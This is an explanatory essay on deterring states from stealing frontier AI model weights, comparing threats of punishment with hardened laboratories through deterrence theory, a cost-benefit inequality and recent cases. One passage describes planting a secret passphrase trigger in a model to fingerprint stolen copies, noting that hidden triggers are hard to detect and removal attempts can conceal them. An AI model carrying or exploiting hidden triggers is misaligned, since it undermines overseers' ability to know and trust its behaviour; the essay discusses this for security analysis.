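# Deterring Theft of Frontier AI Models: Threats of Punishment and Hardened Laboratories

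## Frontier model theft and the two ways to deter it

Frontier model theft is the unauthorised copying of the weights of one of the most capable AI models of its time. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. A rival state has reason to steal them because it would gain a system that took the victim years of research and a great deal of money to build.

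Governments and analysts disagree about how to deter a state from stealing frontier AI models. Some would threaten it with sanctions, indictments or retaliation in kind. Others would defend laboratories so well that an attempt looks hopeless. A third group doubts that threats work against hackers at all and would rather disrupt their operations continuously. All three disagree about how a would-be thief decides whether to try, so it helps to start with that decision.

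### What a thief would take

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights. The weights start out roughly random. Training software repeatedly runs enormous amounts of data through the network, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The result is a set of computer files that can be copied like any others.

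Almost all of the expense of a frontier model lies in producing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, cites an estimate of up to $400 million for a single large training run in 2024. The weights are the product of all that spending on computing power, data collection and processing, and refinements to the algorithms, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out. Someone who acquires them could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The thief still has to pay for the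 break-in and for the chips to run the model, but skips the training run and the months of work behind it.

Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft. If it does, it cannot get the copy back.

Much of what American officials call theft is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the common version, in which the distiller sends prompts to a strong model, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model on the pairs. Sokhansanj objects to the word "theft" because nobody breaks into the developer's systems or downloads the model's files. Anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs, so a trade-secret claim would be hard to sustain, although the false identities behind the larger campaigns may well break computer-crime law. The looser usage has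 stuck anyway. A House bill of April 2026 aimed at distillation is titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and in September three US agencies accused six China-based firms of industrial-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The difference matters for deterrence because a developer can interrupt distillation by closing the distiller's accounts, but can't cut off a thief who has the weights. The distiller also has to train its own model and gets only an approximation of some of the original's abilities, while the thief has the original model.

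Thieves can also steal algorithmic secrets, the methods a company uses to build its models, including network designs, ways of processing data, and the software around the model. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google in 2022 and 2023. The case often comes up in discussions of model theft, but it concerned documents, not weights. Algorithmic secrets help a rival train better models, but the rival must still find the chips and pay for the training. They are harder to guard in one respect, since an employee can memorize them, which nobody can do with the weights of a frontier model. Stolen weights provide a finished model at once but do not by themselves show how to make the next one, so the stolen model gradually becomes outdated.

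### Punishment and denial

*Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines deterrence as creating conditions under which an adversary holds back because it believes it would lose more than it gained by acting. There are two ways to do this. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act. Deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed, or unlikely to benefit the adversary if it does. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, calls this perhaps the most significant distinction in the academic literature on nuclear deterrence.

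The distinction between denial and punishment comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who drew it in a 1959 Princeton monograph and discussed the wider relation between deterrence and defense in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Snyder was writing about a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Denial meant having forces that could stop the invader from taking territory, and punishment meant threatening nuclear retaliation. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita draws a comparison from the 1959 monograph that also applies surprisingly well to computer networks. Under denial, the attacker can be fairly sure of meeting a response and can estimate the damage, which is modest. Under punishment, the threatened damage is far greater but harder to estimate, and the attacker has more reason to doubt that it will come, because the defender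 may hold back for fear of retaliation in return.

Well-built access controls at a laboratory resist every intruder at any hour, without a minister having to decide anything. A government imposing sanctions must identify a culprit and decide to act each time. Uribe and colleagues say an advantage of denial is that it does not require rapid, high-confidence attribution (establishing who carried out an intrusion).

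Snyder carefully distinguished deterrence by denial from defence, since the two are easy to confuse. In the passage Yamashita quotes, deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. A laboratory that stops an intrusion has defended itself, but it has deterred an intruder only if the intruder expected to fail and so never tried.

A strong defence that nobody outside the company knows about will block thieves without deterring them, while a weak one with a strong reputation will deter them until somebody tests it. Laboratories therefore face a difficult choice about what to publicise, because a defence deters only adversaries who believe in it, and the details that would convince a skilled adversary are often the ones that would help it break in. The difference between blocking and deterring theft also affects how to interpret the evidence.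 OpenAI has reported, as Mahmood notes, that a Chinese group called SweetSpecter has been trying to get into the company since at least 2024 with spear phishing, deceptive messages tailored to individual employees. If OpenAI stopped every attempt, its defences worked, but they did not deter the group from trying.

### The deterrence condition

Theorists have long put the attacker's calculation into simple formulas. Yamashita gives one by the political scientist Alexander George, under which deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

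*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

Here *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* the cost to the attacker, *R* the damage it expects to suffer, and *B* the benefit of the attack. The formula fits an invasion better than a theft. The benefit counts only if no retaliation comes, which is reasonable if a counter-attack would undo the conquest, but a thief who suffers sanctions still has the weights. The attacker's costs count only if retaliation does come, whereas an intelligence service pays its hackers either way. A state must also identify the thief before it can retaliate, and the single probability *p* does not show this step separately, though it matters a great deal in cyberspace.

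A version suited to model theft can be built up from the thief's point of view. With probability *s* the operation succeeds and yields a model worth *V*. The operation costs *c* regardless. With probability *a* the victim works out who was responsible, and with probability *r* a penalty then follows, which costs the thief *L*. The expected gain from trying is therefore *sV* − *c* − *arL*. Taking the gain from staying at home as zero, a calculating thief holds back when

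*sV* < *c* + *arL*

| Term | Meaning | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chance that the theft succeeds | Denial: stronger defences lower it |
| *V* | Value of the stolen model to the thief | Denial: anything that makes the copy less useful lowers it |
| *c* | Cost of the operation: staff, tools, bribes, time | Denial: harder targets raise it |
| *a* | Chance that the victim identifies the thief | Punishment: better attribution raises it |
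| *r* | Chance that the penalty follows once the victim has identified the thief | Punishment: a more credible threat raises it |
| *L* | Cost of the penalty to the thief | Punishment: heavier penalties raise it |

All six are the thief's estimates, which may be wrong. Strategists call the thief's estimate of *r* credibility, the target's belief that the other side would carry out its threat.

Punishment enters the condition only through the product *arL*, so even an enormous penalty adds nothing if the thief expects to go unnoticed. When defences alone are not enough, the government must threaten a penalty *L* greater than (*sV* − *c*)/(*ar*). Halving the chance of attribution therefore doubles the necessary penalty. A government cannot keep raising the penalty to make up for poor attribution, because imposing a heavier penalty usually hurts the punishing state more as well. The thief knows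 this, so raising *L* may lower *r*.

Denial can act on more of these variables than punishment can. Defences reduce *s*, and RAND's five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, in effect rank defences by the kind of thief against whom they keep *s* low. Defences that force an attacker to spend more raise *c*. Benefit denial reduces *V*. The theft remains possible, but the stolen model is less useful, for instance because the thief lacks the chips to run it widely.

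The two ways to deter theft overlap somewhat. Monitoring inside a laboratory can both stop intruders and leave evidence that identifies them, so the same investment lowers *s* and raises *a*. Snyder conceded, in a line that Yamashita quotes, that nobody could completely separate the two functions. Hardening also supports the threat of punishment, because the lower *sV* is, the smaller the penalty that has to be credible.

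*V* is the value of the stolen model beyond what the thief could have obtained by other means, such as distillation, its own research or a free download. Some developers publish their weights, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in November that it no longer considered Chinese models safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. If that is right, stealing an American model would save China less time in those areas than it once would have. Even a short lead can still be worth a great deal, though, if the capabilities at the frontier are valuable enough.

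States also rarely try only once. Mahmood describes a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, who ran a campaign against American and French aviation companies from about 2013 to 2018. For an organisation this patient, *s* is the chance of success over the whole campaign, which can be high even when each attempt will probably fail. The condition also treats the state as a single actor that both gains the model and bears the penalty. In practice, the agency that gains the model may not be the ministry that has to deal with the sanctions, so a penalty that US officials consider severe may have little influence on the people who make the decision.

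Besides punishment and denial, Uribe and colleagues include two other reasons to hold back, norms and entanglement. Norms deter through damage to the offender's reputation. Entanglement deters because states that depend on each other hurt themselves by harming the other. Both add harms to the right-hand side of the inequality, though some of the harm from entanglement can occur without anyone deciding to punish.

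### What is publicly known about weight theft

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The public evidence from 2026 does not clearly add a case. At the end of September, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few instances of stolen weights were known, which is looser than "none confirmed". The accusations US agencies made that month, which the House Homeland Security Committee took up in the foreword to its November report, concerned the harvesting of model outputs.

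Some people inside the laboratories reportedly think nation-states regularly steal frontier weights. Mahmood bases this claim on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which interviewed employees of American developers. Researchers at one company were said to joke that it was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work. This evidence is thin, since it is a think tank's account of another organisation's account of what unnamed employees suspect, and the think tank's brief urges Congress to go on the offensive against China. Yet the employees are better placed than most to judge how easy a theft would be, and Mahmood also cites press reports that companies discouraged their security staff from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses.

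Good defences are unlikely to explain the absence of confirmed cases, since Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Perhaps no capable state has yet made a determined attempt, or one has succeeded without the theft becoming public. Uribe and colleagues warn that victims of a cyber intrusion may not learn of it for weeks or months, and companies that do find out have commercial reasons to keep it private. A would-be thief who expects the victim not to notice or disclose the theft will put *a* close to zero, so even a severe penalty will do little to deter an attempt.

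In September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their models' weights, Alper reported. The companies did not immediately comment. Data on attempts would be better evidence about deterrence than any count of successful thefts, because a deterred thief does not make the attempt.

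## The case for relying on hardened laboratories

Stealing a model's weights is espionage, and many specialists doubt that threats can stop one government from spying on another. If they are right, only the difficulty of the theft is likely to discourage a would-be thief.

### Why threats are weak against spies

Some writers hold that deterrence does not apply to cyber espionage. Several made this case in the debate over the SolarWinds breach. In 2020 the security firm FireEye discovered that hackers, whom US officials linked to Russian intelligence, had used network-monitoring software from the American company SolarWinds to enter federal agencies and thousands of businesses. Members of both parties in Congress demanded retaliation. Borghard (2021), in *Punitive Response to SolarWinds Would Be Misplaced, But Cyber Deterrence Still Matters*, replied that deterrence is meant for acts, such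 as attacks on other states, that fall outside the routine business of states. Because every state spies, she argued, threatening to retaliate for spying makes little sense. She would put defences, intelligence sharing and counterintelligence first.

According to the Hoover Institution's *Everybody Spies in Cyberspace. The U.S. Must Plan Accordingly*, deterrence requires that the victim identify the culprit quickly, that the culprit have crossed a clear line, and that the punishment be credible and known in advance. Cyber espionage tends to meet none of these conditions. The SolarWinds intruders were inside government networks for months before FireEye, itself a victim, noticed them. The United States also spies on a massive scale, which makes it hard to draw a convincing line. When Chinese hackers took 22 million security-clearance records from a US government agency, James Clapper, then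 the director of national intelligence, said that one had to salute them and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

International law offers little help in deterring theft by intelligence agencies. In *Shape or Deter?*, Godefrey (2022), a British government analyst writing under a pen name, cites the conclusion of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the standard reference on international law in cyberspace, that cyber espionage is generally not unlawful. Godefrey also does not expect threats to make any agency stop hacking, because an agency that stopped would risk failing at the job its government set it.

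Threats may work better against acts more violent than theft. According to Borghard, the United States has escaped a major cyberattack arguably because it has credible military options for responding to one. Copying a file destroys nothing, so a government that discovers a theft will probably have to choose among milder responses such as sanctions, indictments and expulsions.

Spies are also harder to identify than other attackers. Glaser (2011), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, argues that people exaggerate the attribution problem, because a state that damages a power grid to force a concession has to reveal who it is and what it wants. But a thief makes no demands and can stay hidden, so Glaser concedes that poor attribution undermines the deterrence of espionage and data theft.

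In terms of the deterrence condition, *sV* < *c* + *arL*, spies can expect a low chance of identification (*a*), a low chance of a response (*r*) and a bearable penalty (*L*). But this argument is limited, because universal spying makes protests sound hypocritical without showing that an intelligence agency would ignore a large enough penalty. Washington has also long treated hacking for commercial advantage as unacceptable while tolerating hacking for national security. Stealing model weights could count as either, because they are a company's property and may be militarily useful. Godefrey suggests that Beijing may have read its 2015 pledge not to steal for commercial gain as permitting theft that serves the nation, and a Chinese agency could defend taking a frontier model in the same way.

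Borghard acknowledges that states sometimes retaliate to show that they won't tolerate a certain kind of spying. She adds that such a norm means little unless the state follows it too. By that standard, a US declaration that model weights are off limits would mean little if US agencies were trying to steal the weights of Chinese models.

### What denial can do without

A laboratory can deter a thief that expects no penalty, even if nobody can identify the thief or is willing to punish it. The deterrence condition in this case is *sV* < *c*. If a stolen model would be worth $1 billion and the operation would cost $50 million, the thief is deterred as long as it puts its chance of success below 5%.

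In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests a different target, that of making weights cost far more to steal than to recreate. This follows from the meaning of *V*, because a state that could train an equal model itself gains from theft only the training cost and the time it saves. If the break-in costs more than both together, theft is not worthwhile even when success is certain. This would be a demanding standard. Brundage notes that the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, so states have paid more for one operation than the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to develop. The reasoning fails for a country that lacks the chips or the researchers to train such a model at any price.

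Hardening also works against thieves who have little to lose. Sanctions matter to China because it trades so widely. North Korea has far fewer links to the world economy, and an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, suggests that this isolation makes cyberattacks more attractive to it. Terrorist groups are even harder to punish because, as Glaser says, they offer no good targets for retaliation. A well-protected laboratory resists all of these thieves, whereas a government relying on threats would need a different threat for each.

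Hardened laboratories resist some attackers better than others. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) gives denial a larger role against non-state attackers than against major states, whose intelligence services can get through most defences with enough time and effort. Hardening therefore protects more reliably against North Korea and criminal gangs than against China, the thief most American writers have in mind.

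Defences also still work when deterrence fails. Glaser describes three layers of protection: deterrence, defence, and the ability to keep running and rebuild after an attack. Rebuilding helps the owner of a damaged power grid, but it can't undo the theft of model weights. Once a state decides to attempt a theft, the only remaining protections are the laboratory's defences and restrictions on the thief's access to chips.

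### The call to lock down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this position in AI in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He feared above all that China would steal a model capable of automating AI research just before its American developer used it. China could then use copies of the model to build a successor. The United States would lose its lead, and punishing China afterwards would not restore it.

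Aschenbrenner wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like secure military bases. Researchers would hold security clearances and work in rooms designed for classified material. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, or a similar body would constantly test the defences. He included one punishment, imprisonment for leaking secrets, but aimed it at employees, whom American courts can reach.

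Aschenbrenner also used Linwei Ding's theft from Google to show how easy it was to take secrets. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice at the time. Aschenbrenner said Ding was caught only because he did other careless things, such as promptly starting companies in China.

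Aschenbrenner did not think companies could protect their model weights alone. A security expert had told him that China could probably still steal the weights despite an all-out private effort to secure them, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would reduce the chance to single digits. This is one person's guess, and even if it is right, a chance that low might protect a model without deterring attempts to steal it. A 5% chance at a model worth $100 billion is worth $5 billion to the thief, far more than any known hacking operation has cost. Aschenbrenner took some comfort from his belief that China was not yet making its most extreme efforts, so the laboratories only had to stay ahead of Chinese espionage as it intensified.

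He also predicted that key algorithmic breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and public evidence can neither confirm nor rule out secret leaks. Brundage doubts that laboratories can protect most algorithmic secrets. He would focus on protecting the weights, which very few employees need to handle directly.

A year later, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold turned the argument into a regulatory proposal in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025). He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed requiring laboratories to disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold thought disclosure was useful but would not stop spies. He would leave low-risk models largely alone and require state-enforced secrecy for the weights of intermediate ones. High-risk models would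 require government-audited data centres, vetted and cleared staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Regulators would sort models into these tiers by traits such as strategic planning ability and autonomous decision-making.

Arnold gives two reasons for preferring this to law enforcement. Companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state, and prosecutions such as Ding's catch spies only after they have got in. The second reason is somewhat incomplete, because people who favour punishment expect a prosecution to discourage later thefts, even though it comes too late to prevent the one being prosecuted. Arnold does not discuss whether prosecutions have this effect.

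Hardened laboratories would need to protect some models before anyone outside the company knew of them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger to American interests is the theft of unreleased models, not those already in public use.

### Why companies spend too little

AI companies may not harden their laboratories enough unprompted, even though they own the weights and have paid for them. A company weighs only its own losses, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the country.

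Suppose a security measure costs $100 million and reduces the chance of theft by ten percentage points. A company that would lose $500 million from a theft would save $50 million on average, so it would not buy the measure. If the theft would also cost the country $5 billion in lost military and economic advantage, the measure is worth $550 million and someone should pay for it.

The company's own loss could be quite small, because it still has its model and can go on selling it. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of the theft, in which case the company loses neither money nor reputation, even though national security has suffered.

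Competition makes the problem worse because restricting access to weights and dividing up information slows research. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. A company that tightened security alone could lose that lead. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because a 10% slowdown might hurt one laboratory against its competitors, but the country would be better off if all of them accepted it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues add in a 2025 RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, that developers may be less willing to invest in security when they believe their peers are not doing so.

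Mitch and colleagues also give arguments against strict rules. Companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property and reputations, several have published security frameworks, and many have plenty of money and expertise. Strict rules could shut out smaller firms or slow American developers while Chinese developers face no similar burden. These are good reasons to design the rules carefully, but a theft would still harm the country more than the company. The gap is widest for state espionage, because a foreign intelligence service may use a stolen model without competing for the company's customers.

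The usual remedies are to require security or share its cost. Arnold describes federal spending on laboratory security as a co-investment, and Brundage wants governments to help fund tools that every company can use. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches and judge government-enforced standards the most likely to produce defences against states, but also the most burdensome for industry.

### Whether failure discourages a thief

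Hardened laboratories might block attempts without discouraging them. Glaser raises this problem with denial in general, since an adversary who expects to fail may try anyway if it has little to lose. Critics of NATO's conventional strategy during the Cold War similarly complained that the Soviet Union would lose only soldiers and equipment in a failed invasion. Glaser thinks the problem is almost certainly worse in cyberspace, where attacking is "essentially costless". If *c* is close to zero, *sV* < *c* fails for any real chance of success.

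Soesanto (2022) adds in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* that attackers may not weigh an attack's benefits against its drawbacks at all, and that a conspicuously secure system might attract the most skilled and persistent of them. He also finds no correlation in the available data between spending on cybersecurity and the number of breaches. But organisations that attract more attacks probably also spend more on security, which weakens this evidence.

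Supporters of denial can reply that attackers lose something when they fail. An intrusion may depend on an undisclosed software flaw, on malware that defenders have never seen or on a recruited employee. Once the defenders discover one of these, it may be useless against them and, if they share what they learned, against others too. The Hoover Institution makes this point about America's own cyberweapons, and it applies equally to a thief's. Soesanto likewise describes exhausting an attacker's time, patience and resources as one way denial is supposed to work.

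The cost of each failure matters especially when a thief can keep trying. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the thief will need a hundred attempts on average. At $10,000 per attempt, stealing the model costs $1 million, which is cheap for a frontier model. If each attempt uses up $5 million worth of tools and staff time, the theft costs $500 million, and training a model of one's own starts to look sensible.

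The balance of costs between attacker and defender varies widely among weapons. *The Cyber Deterrence Problem* (Brantly, 2018) estimates that Russian air-defence missiles cost roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent on stealth aircraft to overcome them. Israel's Iron Dome, by contrast, fires two $50,000 interceptors at a rocket that costs Hamas between $500 and $1,000, so the defender spends at least a hundred times as much as the attacker. Deceptive emails are like the rockets, cheap enough for an attacker to fail every day, while an operation tailored to a single laboratory is much more like the stealth aircraft. Maritime Review's *Book Review* of Martin Libicki's *Cyberspace in Peace and War* reports that harder targets push attackers from general-purpose tools towards target-specific operations, so hardening may make each attempt more expensive.

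The reply depends on defenders noticing the failures, because an intruder that gives up undetected can use its tools again. Soesanto reports that even after public exposure, most state-linked groups change their methods and continue, and he knows of only one, the Chinese group APT3, that vanished entirely. For a state that can absorb the losses, Glaser sees combining strong defences with a threat to retaliate as a partial solution.

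## The case for threatening punishment

Hardened laboratories offer the least protection against a major state with the money and patience to keep trying. People who favour punishment assume that such a state will probably get in eventually, so they want the state to expect consequences that outweigh the value of the model.

### Deterring hackers as the police deter burglars

The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, thinks deterring hackers is more like deterring crime than deterring nuclear attack. Sceptics of cyber deterrence often have the nuclear case in mind, where success means that no attack ever comes. With crime, the police don't catch every offender, and crime continues, but the risk of prison still discourages some people. Nye's example is Ross Ulbricht, who went to prison for running Silk Road, an online black market, even though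 he used anonymising software and took payment in Bitcoin. Nye argues that dramatic cases like this can deter others.

On this view, constant spying does not prove that threats have failed, since there might have been even more without them. A threat that halved the number of attempts on frontier models would be worth making. The comparison with crime is limited, though, because a country can tolerate some burglaries but could lose its lead through a single theft if the stolen model could automate AI research, as Aschenbrenner feared. Preventing only some thefts is more useful with ordinary frontier models, which go out of date, because a rival falls further behind when it steals less often.

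Nye also argues that a victim need not answer hacking with hacking. When a senator complained in 2015 that the United States was fighting a cyber war with its hands tied, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that the response could come from outside cyberspace. Nye cites Martin Libicki's ladder of responses, which runs from diplomatic measures through economic penalties and cyberattacks to physical and finally nuclear force. No government would use physical or nuclear force over a stolen model, but economic penalties alone range from refusing a few export licences to cutting a company off from American banks.

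What works depends, for Nye, on whom a government wants to deter and from what. He compares four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | How it discourages an attack | Must the victim identify the attacker? | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Threatens a cost afterwards | Yes | States and non-state groups |
| Denial | Makes the attack look futile or too laborious | No | Small states and criminals, less so major intelligence services |
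| Entanglement | The damage rebounds on the attacker | No | Major trading states such as China, hardly North Korea |
| Norms | The attacker loses reputation | To some degree | Major states, less so rogue ones |

Entanglement is strongest against China, where denial is weakest. But Nye's example of entanglement is a Chinese attack on the American power grid, which would hurt China's own economy. Copying a model doesn't disrupt trade, so entanglement alone would do little to discourage it. Close economic ties are more useful as a means of punishment, because they give Washington something to withhold from China after a theft. Nye gives punishment a smaller role than it has in nuclear strategy and expects more from combining it with good defences.

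Nye responds to the attribution problem by arguing that attribution comes in degrees and is often good enough, depending on who has to be convinced. The victim's government needs fairly high confidence, partly so that a third party cannot trick it into a conflict, but it can use spies and intercepted messages as well as traces on the network. The attacker knows what it did but can never be sure how well it hid its role. The public may want evidence that the government would prefer to keep secret. After hackers damaged Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the American claim that North Korea was responsible. Their doubts eased only after a leak to the press, which exposed a valuable source by suggesting that US agencies had access to North Korean networks.

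Deterrence depends mainly on what the thief believes. A thief who suspects that American agencies are reading its messages may overestimate *a*, the chance of being identified. A government also has time to investigate, since it can impose sanctions a year after the theft, though Nye notes that quick attribution deters better.

### Why defences may deter less than expected

Governments have relied on denial in cyberspace for years, and attacks have kept increasing. *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), a report from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why good defences discourage so few attackers. The first is that hackers who fail lose at most some of their tools, which Siebens and Pytlak think adds little to the cost of the next attack. An army, by contrast, loses soldiers and equipment in a failed assault, so its next assault is weaker. The second reason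 is that attackers learn about the defences from failed attacks.

Learning from failures can make theft much cheaper for a patient thief. The thief in the earlier example spends $5 million on each attempt and has a 1% chance of success, so a successful theft costs $500 million on average. If the chance instead rises by one percentage point after each failure, the thief needs only about 12 attempts on average, and the cost drops to about $60 million. Defenders can also learn from failed attacks if they notice them, so the chance of success might equally fall over time. Siebens and Pytlak are also writing about the mass of everyday attacks, not operations tailored to a single laboratory.

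Siebens and Pytlak conclude that cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve, because only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. A government that wants to deter everything, or does not know what it wants to deter, will almost certainly fail. They think vague limits make attackers less cautious, because attackers keep probing until something provokes a response, yet many governments deliberately leave their limits vague in the hope that uncertainty will have the opposite effect. To deter model theft, a government would therefore have to say in advance which models it cares about and what it would do to anyone who stole them.

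Microsoft funded Siebens and Pytlak's report, which mentions that the company blocks 600 million attacks on its customers a day, so Microsoft has an interest in the argument that industry cannot bear the burden of defence alone. Siebens and Pytlak state that the conclusions are their own, and their reasoning about failed attacks does not depend on who funded it. They also acknowledge that countries that other governments have publicly blamed do not appear to have changed their behaviour much, and they want more research on whether sanctions deter at all. They add that states rarely punish spying harshly because they do not want their own spies treated the same way. The report is therefore stronger evidence that denial has disappointed than that punishment would work better.

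### Why model theft may be easier to punish

Most espionage is hard to punish. The security-clearance records that Chinese hackers took from the US government would have been useful to almost any intelligence service, could be used in secret, and made no company any money. Stolen model weights are different, at least when the thief wants to use them commercially. Fewer organizations could use them that way, the thief would have to offer the model publicly, and a company would make money from it.

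Few states could make full use of a stolen frontier model, so investigators of a theft would have a short list of suspects. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%, which leaves about 12% for all other countries combined. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post marked as hastily written, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with the model's developer on price.

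However, the list is short only for large-scale use. A state needs far fewer chips to run a model for a small team than to serve millions of customers, and that team could still do harm. Banerjee points out that a thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. North Korea might be able to do that. Motive can also mislead investigators. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, according to Nye, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

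Developers may also be able to recognise a stolen model once it is in use. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a recognisable way only to a secret passphrase, then test a suspicious product by typing the phrase. This would work even if nobody had noticed the break-in, and the evidence would be easier to publish than an intercepted message. The thief could try to train the response away, but Mahmood cites research showing that hidden triggers are hard to find and that attempts to remove them can instead conceal them further.

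Weaker resemblances between models are much less conclusive evidence of theft. Mahmood notes that an early DeepSeek model often identified itself as ChatGPT, which he takes as a sign that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, a practice known as distillation. A thief could privately use a stolen model to produce training data for a new one, and the new model's resemblance to the original would then look like distillation rather than theft.

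Chinese companies may also be starting to restrict access to their models. They have usually published the weights of their best models, so outsiders could inspect them. In November 2026, however, Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Outsiders can still type a passphrase into a model that is available only online, but they could not if the company offered it only inside China. Draft Chinese rules might restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models.

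Secret use is the most serious problem. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China had had limited reasons to steal AI, but that these were growing because the leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that the public could not try, and said China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Lohn added that AI companies are even more attractive targets because they hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws. A military unit that used a stolen model to break into foreign networks would have no reason to show the model to anyone, and the victims would see what looked like ordinary hacking.

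Banerjee likewise thinks the most valuable thing to steal is a model that speeds up AI research and that its developer still uses only internally. The thief would use it internally too. Human spies or intercepted messages might still expose the theft, but the victim would then face the same difficulty as after the Sony attack, because it would not want to reveal that evidence.

A threat's effect therefore depends on how a model's value divides between public and secret use. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to a state, $600 million of it from commercial products and $400 million from secret work. An attempt to steal it costs $50 million and has a 20% chance of success, so without any threat the state expects to gain $150 million. Now suppose the threat deters the state from ever releasing the model, but the state is sure that nobody would detect secret use. It still expects to gain $30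 million, so it goes ahead. If secret use were worth only $200 million, it would expect to lose $10 million and would not try. The threat in effect reduces *V* by keeping the model off the market, but the developments Lohn describes shift value towards secret use.

### The companies that would benefit

A company that sells products built on a stolen model has customers to lose, unlike an intelligence agency. Nye mentions proposals to let victims sue foreign companies that profit from stolen trade secrets, and to bar imports of goods made with them. These would work much like laws against receiving stolen property. If no company dares to use the stolen model, the agency has less reason to steal it for them. An import ban would do little about a model that anyone can download, so restricting access to chips and cloud computing would probably be more effective.

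Chinese AI companies depend on American technology. Just Security reports that they have trained models through cloud providers in other countries and carried their data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. A senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. This dependence makes the companies vulnerable, but they are already good at getting around restrictions.

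A penalty also deters only if a company could avoid it by behaving well. A ban on buying the best chips doesn't punish a company that already can't legally buy them. In January 2026 the US government began to consider some exports of advanced chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. This gave it access that it could threaten to withdraw. But that threat is weak if Chinese buyers aren't buying the chips, and Lohn testified in April that, according to the US commerce secretary, China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted ones, apparently because Beijing wanted to build up its own chip industry.

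Foreign markets give less leverage than the popularity of Chinese models suggests. The companies give most of their best models away, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. They would lose influence more than income if other countries shunned their models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes openness as the way these companies gained trust and worldwide adoption at the cost of revenue. Beijing may now be willing to give up some of that reach. The rules it proposed in October would ban or require licences for the export of 40 more technologies, some of them in AI.

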